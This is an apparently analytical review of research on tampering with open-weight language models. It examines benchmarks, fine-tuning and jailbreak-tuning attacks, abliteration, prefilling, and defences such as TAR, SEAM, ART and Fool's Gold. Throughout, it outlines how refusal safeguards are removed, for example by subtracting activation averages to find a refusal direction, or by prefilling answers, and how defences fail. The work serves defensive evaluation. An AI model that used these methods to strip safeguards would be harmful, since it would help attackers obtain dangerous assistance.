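Gaps of 0.01 or 0.02 are too small to support a full ranking. Even with all 313 StrongREJECT questions, the score in a single cell could be off by up to about 0.046 at 90% confidence. If the errors in the 21 columns were independent, each average would be accurate to within about 0.01, and the difference between two averages to within about 0.014. But six of the columns are versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and most of the others come in closely related pairs, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

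The two plain fine-tuning attacks show how fragile such gaps are. In the February version, LoRA did at least as much harm as full-parameter fine-tuning in 14 of 21 models. In the KDD version, which uses more harmful data, full-parameter fine-tuning is ahead by 0.01. I would treat them as equally strong, or pick LoRA if testing only one, because it needs less compute.

The evidence for the top-ranked attack is better. If the seven malicious attacks were equally strong, each would come first in about three models, so 14 first places are unlikely to be luck, even when the columns are related. But the attack leads plain LoRA by only 0.03, and the other two kinds of jailbreak-tuning score below plain LoRA. The paper's main finding, that jailbreak-tuning is typically the most severe attack, therefore holds for one of the three variants.

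*Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), the original study of these attacks, handled the uncertainty more carefully by calculating confidence intervals for each attack's rank as well as its score. It found with 95% confidence that competing objectives was the most effective attack against GPT-4o, but only that it was among the top three against Gemini 1.5 Flash. Rank intervals for TamperBench would probably show several of its attacks tied.

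The same study may explain why the gaps are so small. Murphy and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B with different shares of harmful data, learning rates and numbers of passes through the data. At the extremes, all the attacks did similar amounts of harm, either little or a lot, and competing objectives did more harm than the others only in between. TamperBench trains only on harmful examples and searches for the most damaging settings, which pushes most attacks towards the maximum harm. The framing may matter more to an attacker who has to hide a few harmful examples from a company's filters than to one who has the weights.

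### The heatmap by column

All 21 models score above 0.74 under their most successful attack. The University of Waterloo, where several of the team work, presented this result in a press release, *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, which describes the sample as 21 of the most popular open-weight models. That description is generous, since the set includes five research versions of one Llama model and eight base models. Base models have little or no safety training to remove, so their high scores after an attack are less surprising.

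Base models can also look safe before an attack because they don't answer requests. Hossain and colleagues read ten outputs from each of several models. The smallest Llama base model continued the text of the request nine times out of ten and never answered it. After LoRA fine-tuning on harmful data, it gave some kind of reply to eight of the ten. The attack had taught it to answer requests in general, as well as harmful ones.

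Post-training seems to have opposite effects in the two larger families. After malicious attacks, the post-trained Qwen3 models are less harmful than their base versions, while the post-trained Llama models are more harmful. The parts of the StrongREJECT score, averaged over those attacks, help to explain this:

| Model | Refusals | Specificity (1–5) | Convincingness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, base | 9% | 4.76 | 4.65 |
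| Qwen3-4B, post-trained | 15% | 4.60 | 4.51 |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 10% | 4.80 | 4.72 |
| Qwen3-8B, post-trained | 11% | 4.73 | 4.64 |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 10% | 4.78 | 4.71 |
| Llama-3-8B, post-trained | 10% | 4.82 | 4.75 |

Under the StrongREJECT formula, these averages imply that post-training lowers harm by about 0.09 in Qwen3-4B and 0.03 in Qwen3-8B, and raises it by about 0.01 in Llama-3-8B. There is therefore hardly any difference at eight billion weights. The contrast is clearer in the smallest Llama model, where the post-trained version refuses 12% of requests, compared with 20% without post-training, and gives more specific answers. This is probably because post-training makes Llama better at following instructions, and it keeps that skill after the attack.

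Stronger attacks may have removed most of Qwen3-8B's advantage over the base model. In the February version, the post-trained model averaged 0.74 and the base model 0.83, a gap three times as large as in the later version. Qwen's post-training might make attacks take more effort without limiting the final damage much.

### Why small models look resistant

Smaller models tend to have paler columns, mostly because their answers are worse. After malicious attacks, the smallest Qwen3 base model averages 0.76 and the largest 0.84, but they refuse at nearly the same rate (12% and 10%).

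Dividing each score by the share of requests that the model did not refuse gives the average quality of its answers:

$$\frac{0.76}{0.88} \approx 0.86 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.84}{0.90} \approx 0.93.$$

If the small model had refused only 10% of requests, its score would have risen by less than 0.02. The other 0.06 of the gap comes from worse answers. A defence that made a model less capable would lower its score in the same way, which is one reason to look at refusals separately.

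The utility bound can also lower a small model's score. When Hossain and colleagues relaxed it from 10% to 20%, harm rose especially sharply in Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, because the stricter bound had excluded copies of these models that were more harmful.

### The released defences

Of the five released defences, only TAR clearly preserves refusals. After malicious attacks, the TAR model refuses 38% of harmful requests on average, compared with 10% for the undefended model. Models with the other four defences refuse about 9% to 13%. Under the most successful attack, however, TAR's harm score is only 0.12 lower than the undefended model's.

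TAR also greatly reduces the model's utility. Before any attack, the defended model scores 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model and about 0.10 for random guessing. Part of the loss comes from answer formatting. In the February version, which measured TAR at 0.16, the model failed to give an answer letter 22% of the time. A more lenient judge that accepted answers without a letter raised the score to 0.24, still far below the other defences.

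TAR's low starting score makes its column hard to interpret. A relative loss of 10% from 0.18 is less than two percentage points, or about ten questions out of 560. That is roughly the size of the sampling error, so which attacked copies count depends partly on chance. Even the copies that count come from a model that could give an attacker little help with anything difficult.

CRL shows how much a verdict can depend on the strength of the attacks. In an abstract for a workshop at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, Hossain and colleagues called it often the most robust defence and the best at preserving ability, under its earlier name, Triplet. The KDD abstract drops that claim and concludes that current alignment-stage defences largely fail. Between the two full versions of the paper, the testers had made several changes:

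| | February version | KDD version |
|---|---|---|
| Data for the harmful LoRA attack | 64 examples | 1,350 examples |
| Data for jailbreak-tuning | 5,000 examples, 2% harmful | 1,350 examples, all harmful |
| Questions in the utility test | 140 | 560 |
| Lowest worst-case score of any model | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Refusals after malicious attacks, no defence | 15% | 10% |
| Refusals after malicious attacks, CRL | 38% | about 9% to 13% |
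| Refusals after malicious attacks, TAR | 32% | 38% |

CRL's advantage in refusals disappeared, while TAR's grew. Because several things changed at once, the table can't show why CRL lost its advantage, but the most likely cause is the larger amount of harmful data. CRL had already shown a weakness in February, when it lowered the *average* harm by 0.25 but the worst case by only 0.01, so at least one attack was still getting through.

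### TAR under a second judge

The main heatmap uses GPT-4o-mini as the judge. With the smaller of the two judges that Hossain and colleagues used, TAR lowers the average harm from malicious attacks from 0.76 to 0.41. That drop of 0.35 is much larger than the drop of 0.12 reported as the main result for GPT-4o-mini.

Those two numbers come from different judges, and one is a fall in the average while the other is a fall in the worst case. The refusal rates allow a fairer comparison. GPT-4o-mini counted 38% of the TAR model's answers as refusals, which score zero, so TAR's average under that judge is at most 0.62. The undefended model averages 0.85, so TAR lowers the average by at least 0.23 under GPT-4o-mini, compared with 0.35 under the small judge.

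TAR reduces average harm by both judges' scores, and its worst-case result is modest probably mostly because the attacker can choose the best attack. The size of the average benefit is less certain, because the choice of judge can change the gap between two models as well as the level of their scores. In the February version, the gap between Qwen3-8B and its base version was 0.09 with GPT-4o-mini and 0.13 with the small judge.

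### Rebuilding seven defences

Five released models, all derived from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, are a narrow sample of defences. Hossain and colleagues therefore re-implemented seven defences and applied them to three models. Two of the seven, TAR and CRL, are also represented among the released models. The others are Booster, T-Vaccine, SDD, CTRL and RSN-Tune. CTRL rewrites training data into more predictable text, on the theory that safe answers tend to be predictable. RSN-Tune looks for neurons that respond to harmful requests and trains only those to refuse.

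Outsiders who rebuild a defence can get it wrong, so the team checked each one against a simpler attack or a published result:

| Defence | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Booster | LoRA attack on Llama-2-7B | Harm fell from 0.18 to 0.03 |
| CRL | GCG prompt attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Success rate fell from 15% to 5% |
| CTRL | LoRA attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Harm fell from 0.58 to 0.37, with a large loss on MMLU-Pro |
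| RSN-Tune | Benign fine-tuning | No evidence of a benefit |
| SDD | Experiments from the original paper | Similar pattern, but different numbers |
| T-Vaccine | Fine-tuning with 10% harmful data | 7% harmful answers, compared with 15% in the original paper |
| TAR | Five attacks from the original paper | Average harm fell from 0.760 to 0.717 |

The checks are convincing for Booster and T-Vaccine. CRL also passed, but its check used a prompt attack, so it doesn't show that CRL should survive fine-tuning. SDD worked only after the team raised its learning rate to 40 times the published value. The team found no benefit from RSN-Tune, even with the original developers' code, so the fault may lie in the method or in the test set-up.

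After training on data rewritten by CTRL, the model lost utility because it kept repeating the answer to one of the worked examples in the test prompt. It did the same after training on the original data, so the loss had little to do with CTRL.

With default settings, the seven defences largely failed against the tuned attacks. This is strong evidence against relying on Booster or T-Vaccine as their developers describe them, but it adds little about RSN-Tune, which had shown no effect even in the easier test.

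### Tuning the defences too

Each attack was tuned over 40 trials, but the defences weren't tuned at all, which is an obvious objection to the comparison. Hossain and colleagues responded by tuning two defences, Booster and a simplified form of TAR, over 30 trials each. The simplified TAR simulates one step of fine-tuning and the original simulates 64, so these results don't show how well the original could perform with better settings.

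To keep the number of runs manageable, the search tested each version of a defence against one weakened attack, using attack settings that had worked well on the undefended model. A full search with 30 versions of a defence and 40 trials per version would have taken 1,200 runs for just one attack.

Tuning seemed to work extremely well against the weakened attack. For Booster on Qwen3-8B, it cut the harm score from 0.56 to 0.07. But when the testers attacked the tuned defences at full strength, the harm score was back at 0.82 or more.

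The defence search had probably found settings that stopped one particular attack. It also picked the best of 30 results, so luck would make 0.07 somewhat too low. The search minimised only the harm score, so it did not penalise settings that damaged the model's answers. A developer who tunes a defence against a fixed attack and reports the score from that same attack could publish a number like 0.07 without meaning to mislead.

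These results don't rule out a well-tuned defence. The developers might do better by tuning against several strong attacks, and other defences might respond better to tuning. *INSEP* (2026) is more even-handed, giving each of five defences the same budget of 100 trials.

### How far the results reach

Most of the models are small by current standards. Hossain and colleagues extended their tests to models with 32 and 70 billion weights, but the full grid of defences and attacks covers only models with up to 8 billion. Size alone seems unlikely to protect larger models, since *Refusal Steering Creates Capable and Dangerous Agents* (2026) reports that refusals collapsed in four open-weight families, including the 120-billion-weight gpt-oss, after a different kind of tampering. It is less clear whether defences work better in larger models, because nearly all the evidence comes from small ones.

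TamperBench also tests only refusal-based defences, so their poor results are not evidence against filtering the pretraining data. *Fool's Gold* (2026) criticises large tamper benchmarks for scoring whether safety survives but not whether the extracted content is true.

Even for the defences the benchmark covers, a low harm score would reflect only their performance against its nine attacks, none of which removes the refusal direction from the weights.

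## Attacks that need no training

An attacker can get harmful answers from an open-weight model without fine-tuning it, usually with less effort. A defence that preserves refusal leaves the harmful knowledge in the weights, so the attacker only has to get past the refusal. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* reports that, among Llama 3 models tested without their safeguards, larger models showed more dangerous abilities.

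TAR and SEAM both work by interfering with harmful training, so they have nothing to interfere with if the attacker never trains the model. Kuo and colleagues tested both defences against abliteration and prefilling, two well-known attacks that nobody had systematically tried on them.

### How the two attacks get past refusal

Abliteration removes a model's refusal direction, which the attacker finds by recording the model's activations on harmful and on harmless requests and subtracting one average from the other. The whole attack takes a few hundred example prompts and one graphics card, according to *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026). *Fool's Gold* reports that abliterated copies of nearly every popular open model appear online within days of the model's release.

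There are now many versions of abliteration. Some remove several directions. Arbitrary-Rank Ablation (ARA) adjusts the weights, without identifying a direction, until the model processes harmful requests much as it processes harmless ones. Young tested both approaches on five pairs of older and newer models. After direction-based edits, the newer model's refusal rate ranged from 1 percentage point below the older model's to 37 points above it. After ARA, it ranged from 26 points below to 34 points above. Because the results vary so much, resistance to one version is weak evidence of resistance to another.

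*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) examined why prefilling works in small models. One model with 1.5 billion weights refused all 100 harmful requests when asked directly, but only three after a prefill. A probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations, showed that the model still represented the requests as harmful. The prefill could not have changed this, because the model processes the request before it reaches the prefilled words.

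Kwon then artificially strengthened the harm signal at different points in the answer. Strengthening it in the first half restored refusal for 42% of requests, about as many as strengthening it throughout, while strengthening it only in the second half restored refusal for 6%. Whether the model refuses therefore seems to be determined early in its answer. Prefilling affected a base model without safety training similarly, which suggests that it mostly exploits the ordinary tendency of language models to continue a text consistently.

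### Results for TAR and SEAM

Kuo and colleagues trained their own TAR and SEAM versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested them on three sets of harmful requests. They used the HarmBench judge to identify harmful answers. The table shows attack success rates.

| Requests | Model | No attack | Prefilling | Abliteration | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | No defence | 13% | 20% | 85% | 86% |
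| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% | 73% |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% | 28% |
| AdvBench | No defence | 5% | 10% | 97% | 99% |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0% | 7% | 96% | 88% |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4% | 13% | 62% | 43% |
| HarmBench | No defence | 7% | 11% | 97% | 98% |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 1% | 10% | 93% | 87% |
| HarmBench | TAR | 29% | 27% | 33% | 38% |

SEAM gives almost no protection against abliteration, and its self-destruction does not trigger. The SEAM model scored 63.0% on MMLU before abliteration and 61.5% after, so the attacker gets a compliant model that is still useful.

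TAR held up better, but even before any attack it had lowered the model's MMLU score from 68.0% to 47.4%. On HarmBench, the model also answered more harmful requests with TAR than without a defence. TAR's resistance failed in a Gemma model with one billion weights, where abliteration raised its rate on BeaverTails from 5% to 76%.

The HarmBench figure for TAR is unreliable. Kuo and colleagues report 33% after abliteration in their main results, but 77% in their analysis of smaller attack budgets, for what they describe as the same search. On AdvBench the two figures are 62% and 68%. The paper explains neither difference. If the higher HarmBench figure is correct, TAR resists abliteration much less than the main results suggest. The paper also gives three figures for SEAM on the smallest Llama model (23%, 38% and 43%), so differences of ten or twenty points between its results should be given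 little weight.

Prefilling alone raised the rate by at most ten percentage points in the eight-billion-parameter models, but it had a larger effect in some smaller ones. In a small Qwen model with SEAM, it raised the rate from 1% to 34%, more than abliteration did. Kuo and colleagues used the same opening for every request and expect a more elaborate attack to do better.

### Counting success over many attempts

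The abliteration results combine 96 attacks. Kuo and colleagues edited each of the model's 32 layers separately, at three strengths, and counted a request as broken if any of the 96 edited copies answered it harmfully. The columns for no attack and for prefilling alone involve no such search, so part of abliteration's lead comes from the number of attempts.

TamperBench also tries many settings, but it keeps the single copy that does the most harm across all the questions. Let $s_{r,c}$ be 1 if copy $c$ answers request $r$ harmfully and 0 otherwise, and let $R$ be the set of requests. The two ways of counting are

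$$\text{best copy} = \max_c \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r} s_{r,c}, \qquad \text{any copy} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r} \max_c s_{r,c}.$$

The any-copy rate, the share of requests that at least one copy answers, is never lower than the best single copy's score and can be far higher. If each of 96 copies answered only one of 96 requests, and each answered a different one, the best copy would score about 1% and the any-copy rate would be 100%.

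Kuo and colleagues also measured smaller budgets. They chose the edits either at random or by how well they had worked on a separate set of requests:

| Requests | Defence | No attack | 1 random | 20 random | 1 chosen | 10 chosen | All 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2% | 4% | 39% | 58% | 70% | 73% |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5% | 5% | 19% | 6% | 15% | 26% |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0% | 4% | 49% | 84% | 96% | 96% |
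| AdvBench | TAR | 4% | 13% | 52% | 30% | 52% | 68% |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 1% | 5% | 56% | 8% | 93% | 93% |
| HarmBench | TAR | 29% | 30% | 66% | 40% | 61% | 77% |

The case against SEAM holds even without the generous counting. One well-chosen edit breaks SEAM on 58% of BeaverTails requests and 84% of AdvBench requests. On HarmBench the first edit chosen worked poorly, but trying five was enough to break SEAM on 90% of requests.

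With TAR, by contrast, the best single edit breaks 6% of the BeaverTails requests, hardly above the rate with no attack, so the rise to 26% comes almost entirely from trying many copies. On AdvBench, however, a single edit raises the rate from 4% to 30%.

Someone who holds the weights can run 96 copies, so the any-copy rate describes a possible attack. But a high rate can also come from repetition alone. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each of 160 requests from Llama 2 7B Chat, without any attack, and the judge flagged at least one answer for 83% of the requests. Many of those requests were barely harmful, so the figure is an extreme case. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend sampling the unattacked model repeatedly as a baseline, which Kuo and colleagues do not report.

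The judge's mistakes also accumulate, as they do with Best-of-N. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of answers would wrongly flag at least one of 96 independent answers about 62% of the time. The real effect is smaller because answers to the same request are not independent. It could still account for some of TAR's 26%.

In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) tried 23 kinds of prefill in five variants each. As a control, they also put every request to the model 115 times without a prefill. The control mattered because one DeepSeek-R1 model answered 83% of the requests harmfully at least once in those 115 tries. With all the prefills combined, success came close to 100% for nearly all the models. The best single kind, with five tries per request, reached 74% for GLM-4.7 and over 90% for several others. None of these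 models had TAR or SEAM, but the results suggest that testing with one fixed opening greatly understates what prefilling can do.

The number of attempts can even change which attack looks stronger. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, compared two prompt attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. The one that did worse on a single attempt had overtaken the other by the fifteenth. To predict such curves, they assume that each request has its own chance of success per attempt and that these chances follow a beta distribution. The success rate after $N$ attempts is then roughly

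$$\mathrm{ASR}@N \approx 1 - C N^{-\alpha},$$

where $C$ and $\alpha$ depend on the model, the attack and the judge. A small $\alpha$ means that many requests are almost impossible to break, so extra attempts help slowly. With $\alpha = 0.5$, four times as many attempts halve the share of unbroken requests. From 100 attempts per request, the method predicted the rate at 1,000 to within two percentage points on average. It assumes independent attempts, so it would not apply directly to 96 fixed edits of one model.

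### Training against abliteration

Kuo and colleagues propose abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which defends against abliteration much as TAR defends against fine-tuning. During training, ART simulates an edit of each layer, finds the edit that makes harmful answers most likely, and adjusts the weights to make such answers less likely in the edited model.

In the small Gemma model, ART cut abliteration's success on BeaverTails from 93% to 49% when used alone, from 80% to 64% on top of SEAM, and from 76% to 55% on top of TAR. Used alone, it also made the model refuse 11% of harmless requests, up from none. On the Llama model they tried fine-tuning as well, with a tenth of the attacker's data harmful:

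| Attack | No defence | Vaccine | SEAM | TAR | ART | SEAM + ART | TAR + ART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 76.6% | 56.8% | 73.4% | 50.4% | 76.8% | 73.6% | 43.0% |
| Abliteration | 99.0% | 79.0% | 98.0% | 83.0% | 65.0% | 78.0% | 67.0% |

ART alone does not protect against fine-tuning. Combining it with TAR helps against both attacks, although abliteration still succeeds on two thirds of the requests. These figures are not comparable with the main results because they come from a different judge and a separate set of BeaverTails requests. TAR's rate under abliteration, for example, is 83% here and 26% in the main results.

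ART was tested only against the kind of edit used in its training. According to *INSEP*, the developers of earlier abliteration defences also tested narrowly, each using at most one attack of this family. Decoy direction optimisation shows why this is risky. It plants a false refusal direction for the attacker to find and remove. Young reports that it cut one attack's success rate from 88.7% to 18%, but according to *Fool's Gold*, attackers who estimated the direction again brought the rate back up to 65%.

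Changing what a model learns in pretraining may work better. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining* (2025) abliterated models from seven stages of a safety-pretraining project. The models with only refusal training were the most fragile, while combining filtered data, rephrased text and safety labels gave partial protection.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a workshop study at ICML 2026, had less encouraging results. It covers Qwen3.5-9B, the safety-pretrained SafeLM-1.7B, and a Llama-3.2-1B with a self-destructing safeguard. One attack combined malicious standing instructions with prefilling, and the other removed refusal from the activations. The study found substantial increases in harmful responses and recommends testing prompts, activations and weights before release. Because it tested only one small model for each safeguard, it shows that the safeguards can fail but not how often.

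### A defence that gives wrong answers

Fool's Gold, a defence by Mark Russinovich of Microsoft Azure, assumes that the attacker will remove the model's refusals. It trains the model to give fluent answers with something essential wrong once it has been abliterated, so an attacker who can't tell which answers are wrong can't safely rely on any of them.

The training simulates abliteration and rewards flawed answers only in that state, while separate terms keep the unattacked model close to the original. *Fool's Gold* demonstrates this with a harmless marker phrase. A model trained to produce the phrase under simulated abliteration had a 0.5% probability of producing it before a real attack and a nearly 100% probability after. With ordinary training, the probability fell from 78% before the attack to 0.1% after.

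A measure of compliance can't detect this defence, because the attacked model complies. StrongREJECT can't detect it either, because it gives high scores to the specific, convincing answers that the defence produces. The table compares abliterated models with and without the defence on 50 StrongREJECT questions about illegal goods and services. The last two columns count fatal flaws among the answers that scored at least 0.5.

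| Model | Score, no defence | Score, defended | Fatally flawed, no defence | Fatally flawed, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.79 | 0.74 | 38% | 98% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.78 | 0.89 | 18% | 57% |
| gemma-4-31B | 0.98 | 0.80 | 2% | 87% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.89 | 0.72 | 57% | 76% |

A heatmap of StrongREJECT scores would make the defended Qwen3.5-27B look more dangerous than the undefended one. Detailed marking schemes can fail in the same way. Russinovich falsified 24 high-scoring answers from another benchmark, and none of them lost any marks.

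The fatal-flaw measure is meant to close this gap. GPT-4.1 picks out three to seven critical elements of an answer, such as a quantity or the order of the steps, and scores the weakest one. A flaw is fatal if the procedure would fail as written and a layperson wouldn't know why. Russinovich set the pass marks before taking the measurements they applied to, and dated any later changes. For a defence to pass, at least 40% of the attacked model's answers had to contain a fatal flaw, and the unattacked model had to keep refusing harmful requests and lose little ability. An attack's results counted only if it succeeded. If the defended model still refused too often, Russinovich did not count the refusals in the defence's favour and looked for a stronger attack.

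Seven of the eight models passed. After abliteration, 51% to 90% of their answers to unseen hazardous requests contained a fatal flaw, 27 to 84 percentage points more than without the defence. The eighth model, Qwen3.5-9B, failed because 20% of its answers contained a fatal flaw.

These rates are for single answers, but an attacker can ask more than once. In the strongest sampling attack, the attacker collects 64 answers to a request and takes the most common value for each critical element. Suppose the right temperature appears in 30% of the answers and seven wrong ones appear in 10% each. The attacker then gets the right temperature even though 70% of the answers are wrong. But if half the answers give the same wrong temperature, the attacker gets that one instead.

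Both patterns occurred. Voting produced a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of the requests on Qwen3-14B, 25% on gemma-4-31B and 62.5% on Qwen3.5-27B. Each model was tested on only 24 requests, so 8.3% represents two successes. In a larger test on Qwen3-14B, voting gave a confident result for 15 of 74 requests, but ten of the 15 contained a false critical element. On Qwen3.5-27B it gave 13 confident results, all correct. Although Qwen3.5-27B passed the registered test, a patient attacker could recover most of what the defence was supposed to corrupt.

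The size of the effect also depends on the judge's accuracy. A specialist in chemical and biological weapons re-marked a sample of answers without knowing the judge's verdicts. The specialist confirmed 86% of the fatal flaws the judge had found, but also found fatal flaws in 40% of the answers the judge had passed. Correcting for both kinds of error roughly halves the defence's estimated benefit, though the benefit remains positive in the models the specialist checked.

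An attacker with another source of information can weaken the defence further. Russinovich fine-tuned the abliterated Qwen3-14B on 100 unverified answers from a different abliterated model, which cut the share of fatally flawed answers from 83% to 30%. If the undefended original is public, the attacker can use that instead, so the defence is only useful for a model's first release. It also doesn't stop prompt jailbreaks, which don't change the weights and so don't trigger the false answers.

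## Tests that follow the attack step by step

Abliteration takes a single edit, but fine-tuning changes a model gradually, so testers can measure how long a defence lasts as well as whether it fails. Most tests, including TamperBench, score the model only before and after the attack. As Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) point out in *TamperTest*, a model that stays safe for 400 steps and then collapses can end in the same state as one that fails at step 50, so these tests can fail to show that the first took eight times as much training to break. Their software, presented at an ICLR 2026 workshop, pauses the attack at regular intervals and tests the model each time.

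### The tamper resistance integral

The score at each check is safety times capability:

$$\mathrm{TRS}(t) = S(t)\,C(t).$$

Safety, $S(t)$, is the share of WMDP biology questions that the model gets wrong after $t$ steps. Capability, $C(t)$, is its average accuracy on MMLU, TruthfulQA (a test of common misconceptions) and ARC (school science questions). The two are multiplied, so high safety can't make up for lost capability. If safety is 0.75 and capability is 0.10, their average is 0.43 but their product is 0.08.

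The tamper resistance integral (TRI) is the average of this score over an attack of $T$ steps:

$$\mathrm{TRI} = \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T S(t)\,C(t)\,dt.$$

The published formula leaves out the factor $1/T$, but the published results are all below 1, so the calculation must include it or something equivalent.

Suppose a tester checks two invented models at steps 0, 250 and 500. Joining the three scores with straight lines gives

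$$\mathrm{TRI} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{TRS}(0) + \mathrm{TRS}(250) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{TRS}(500)\right].$$

| Model | Safety at the three checks | Capability | Score at the three checks | TRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails late | 0.70, 0.70, 0.35 | 0.60 throughout | 0.42, 0.42, 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Fails early | 0.70, 0.35, 0.35 | 0.60 throughout | 0.42, 0.21, 0.21 | 0.26 |

A before-and-after test would give both models the same result.

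Dahlgren and Muhamed chose not to average safety and capability separately and then multiply the averages, because a model could then score well by being safe and capable at different times. In the extreme case, a model that is perfectly safe but useless for the first half of the attack, then fully capable but unsafe for the second half, would average 0.5 on each measure, giving a product of 0.25. Its TRI is correctly 0, because it was never safe and useful at once.

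### Eleven models under four attacks

Dahlgren and Muhamed tested eleven models with four attacks that change every weight. Three of the attacks train the model on biology text: scientific documents from the Pile, artificial conversations about biology, and the hazardous documents released with WMDP. The fourth starts with harmless text and switches to harmful text partway through. They ran each attack for 500 steps and tested the model every 100 steps on the same 100 questions from each benchmark.

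| Model | Added defence | TRI (highest first) |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini (Microsoft) | None | 0.358 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | None | 0.334 |
| Llama 3 8B | LAT | 0.321 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None | 0.320 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 0.316 |
| Llama 3 8B | RR | 0.297 |
| Qwen3 4B | None | 0.284 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | None | 0.277 |
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 0.212 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | None | 0.194 |
| Llama 3 8B | TAR | 0.145 |

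The text of the paper gives 0.161 for TAR instead of 0.145, without explaining the difference. TAR comes last either way.

Most of the other places in the ranking are less certain. An accuracy measured on 100 questions has a standard error of about five percentage points, and an error of that size shifts the TRI by about 0.03 for a model with a capability of 0.6. Repeating the test on the same questions doesn't average this error away, although part of it cancels when two models that answered the same questions are compared. When Dahlgren and Muhamed halved the number of examples per training step, the TRI of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.314 to 0.292. They call the ranking stable because this change is small compared with the full range of scores. That is fair for the top and bottom of the table, but seven of the ten gaps between neighbouring models are smaller than this drop of 0.022. At 0.292,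 Llama 3.1 8B would fall below the RR model.

LAT's lead of 0.005 over Llama 3.1 8B is therefore no evidence that LAT helps. The models also differ in more than their defences, since the three defended models are versions of Llama 3, not Llama 3.1.

A deeper problem with ranking ordinary models this way is that nobody removed hazardous biology from Phi-3-Mini or Qwen3, so their "safety" is just the biology they happen not to know. If a model had the same accuracy $a$ on all the tests, its score would be $a(1-a)$, which peaks at 0.25 when the model gets half the questions right and then falls as the model improves. Phi-3-Mini scores higher than that because it does better on the general tests than on hazardous biology. Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest that its carefully made synthetic training data could explain this, which is plausible but untested. Dividing each model's TRI by its score at step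 0 would help separate resistance to the attack from initial ignorance.

Checking every 100 steps is also too infrequent for some defences. Che and colleagues reported that 16 steps of fine-tuning could undo the best unlearning methods, so these defences would fail completely before the first check. In the curves TamperTest records, safety or capability sometimes recovers temporarily. Some of these recoveries may be real, but with only 100 questions, some are probably noise.

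### TAR's safety figure

The TAR model's average safety over the attack looks excellent at 0.917, which means it got only 8.3% of the biology questions right. Random guessing would get 25% right, for a safety of 0.75.

A model that scores far below 0.25, the accuracy expected from guessing, must either be avoiding answers it recognises as right or often failing to give a usable answer. The second is much more likely, because the TAR model also averaged just 14.4% on the general tests, where avoiding right answers would serve no safety purpose. In TamperTest, the model writes out its answer and software looks for the letter of an option. If the software finds no letter, it marks the answer wrong, and on WMDP a wrong answer counts as safe. If every usable answer was a guess, the model gave one to only about a third of the biology questions ($0.083/0.25$).

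This is consistent with the gibberish that Qi and colleagues got from the same defence. It also explains why TAR's developers, who scored only the most likely letter, reported an accuracy of 35.2% after their attacks.

Multiplying by capability correctly puts TAR last. A model that guessed every answer would score about $0.75 \times 0.25 \approx 0.19$, which is higher than TAR's score and about the same as Llama 3.2 1B's. TamperBench found most of TAR's loss of ability before any attack, so the defence itself is probably the main cause, and the low TRI doesn't show that the attack degraded TAR. Reporting unusable answers separately would make the safety figure much easier to interpret.

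### Ten thousand steps against filtered models

All the TamperTest attacks stop at 500 steps. *Deep Ignorance* (August 2025) ran attacks for about twenty times as many steps, to test whether a model resists longer if it never learned the hazardous material. Researchers from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford pretrained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. The stronger of their two data filters removed every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the pretraining documents. The weaker filter used the same list, but in the last phase of training it kept listed documents that a classifier judged harmless.

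The attack made two passes through the 24,453 documents on hazardous biology released with WMDP, a total of 305 million tokens over about 10,000 steps. It took 17 hours on two data-centre GPUs. The team ran it four times, twice with LoRA and twice on all the weights. The filtered models still resisted at the end, while the comparison defences, RR alone and RR combined with LAT, did not. The team puts filtering's advantage over such methods at more than tenfold. It left out TAR, which it considered too expensive and delicate to train.

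The filtered models also passed the test that Qi and colleagues proposed for claims of removed knowledge. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not improve their performance on hazardous biology, whereas RR quickly stopped working. Only one attack did surprisingly well. It changed the model's internal activations, and it worked only when the model could see all four answer options at once. The team suspects that this attack taught the models how to take multiple-choice tests rather than teaching them biology.

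To test whether filtered models can use knowledge supplied in the prompt, the team wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models each question with its abstract. The filtered models answered well. Adding RR stopped them from using the abstracts, but no combination of defences held when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. This failure matters less when the answer is in a single passage, because an attacker who can find the passage can read it without the model's help. It would matter more if the model could combine many sources into a plan, which the questions did not test.

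The team is cautious about how much protection 10,000 steps of resistance provide, because the extra computing costs an attacker little. It expects data to be the bigger obstacle. Creating WMDP's datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and truly dangerous documents may be harder to collect than the fairly harmless stand-ins WMDP uses.

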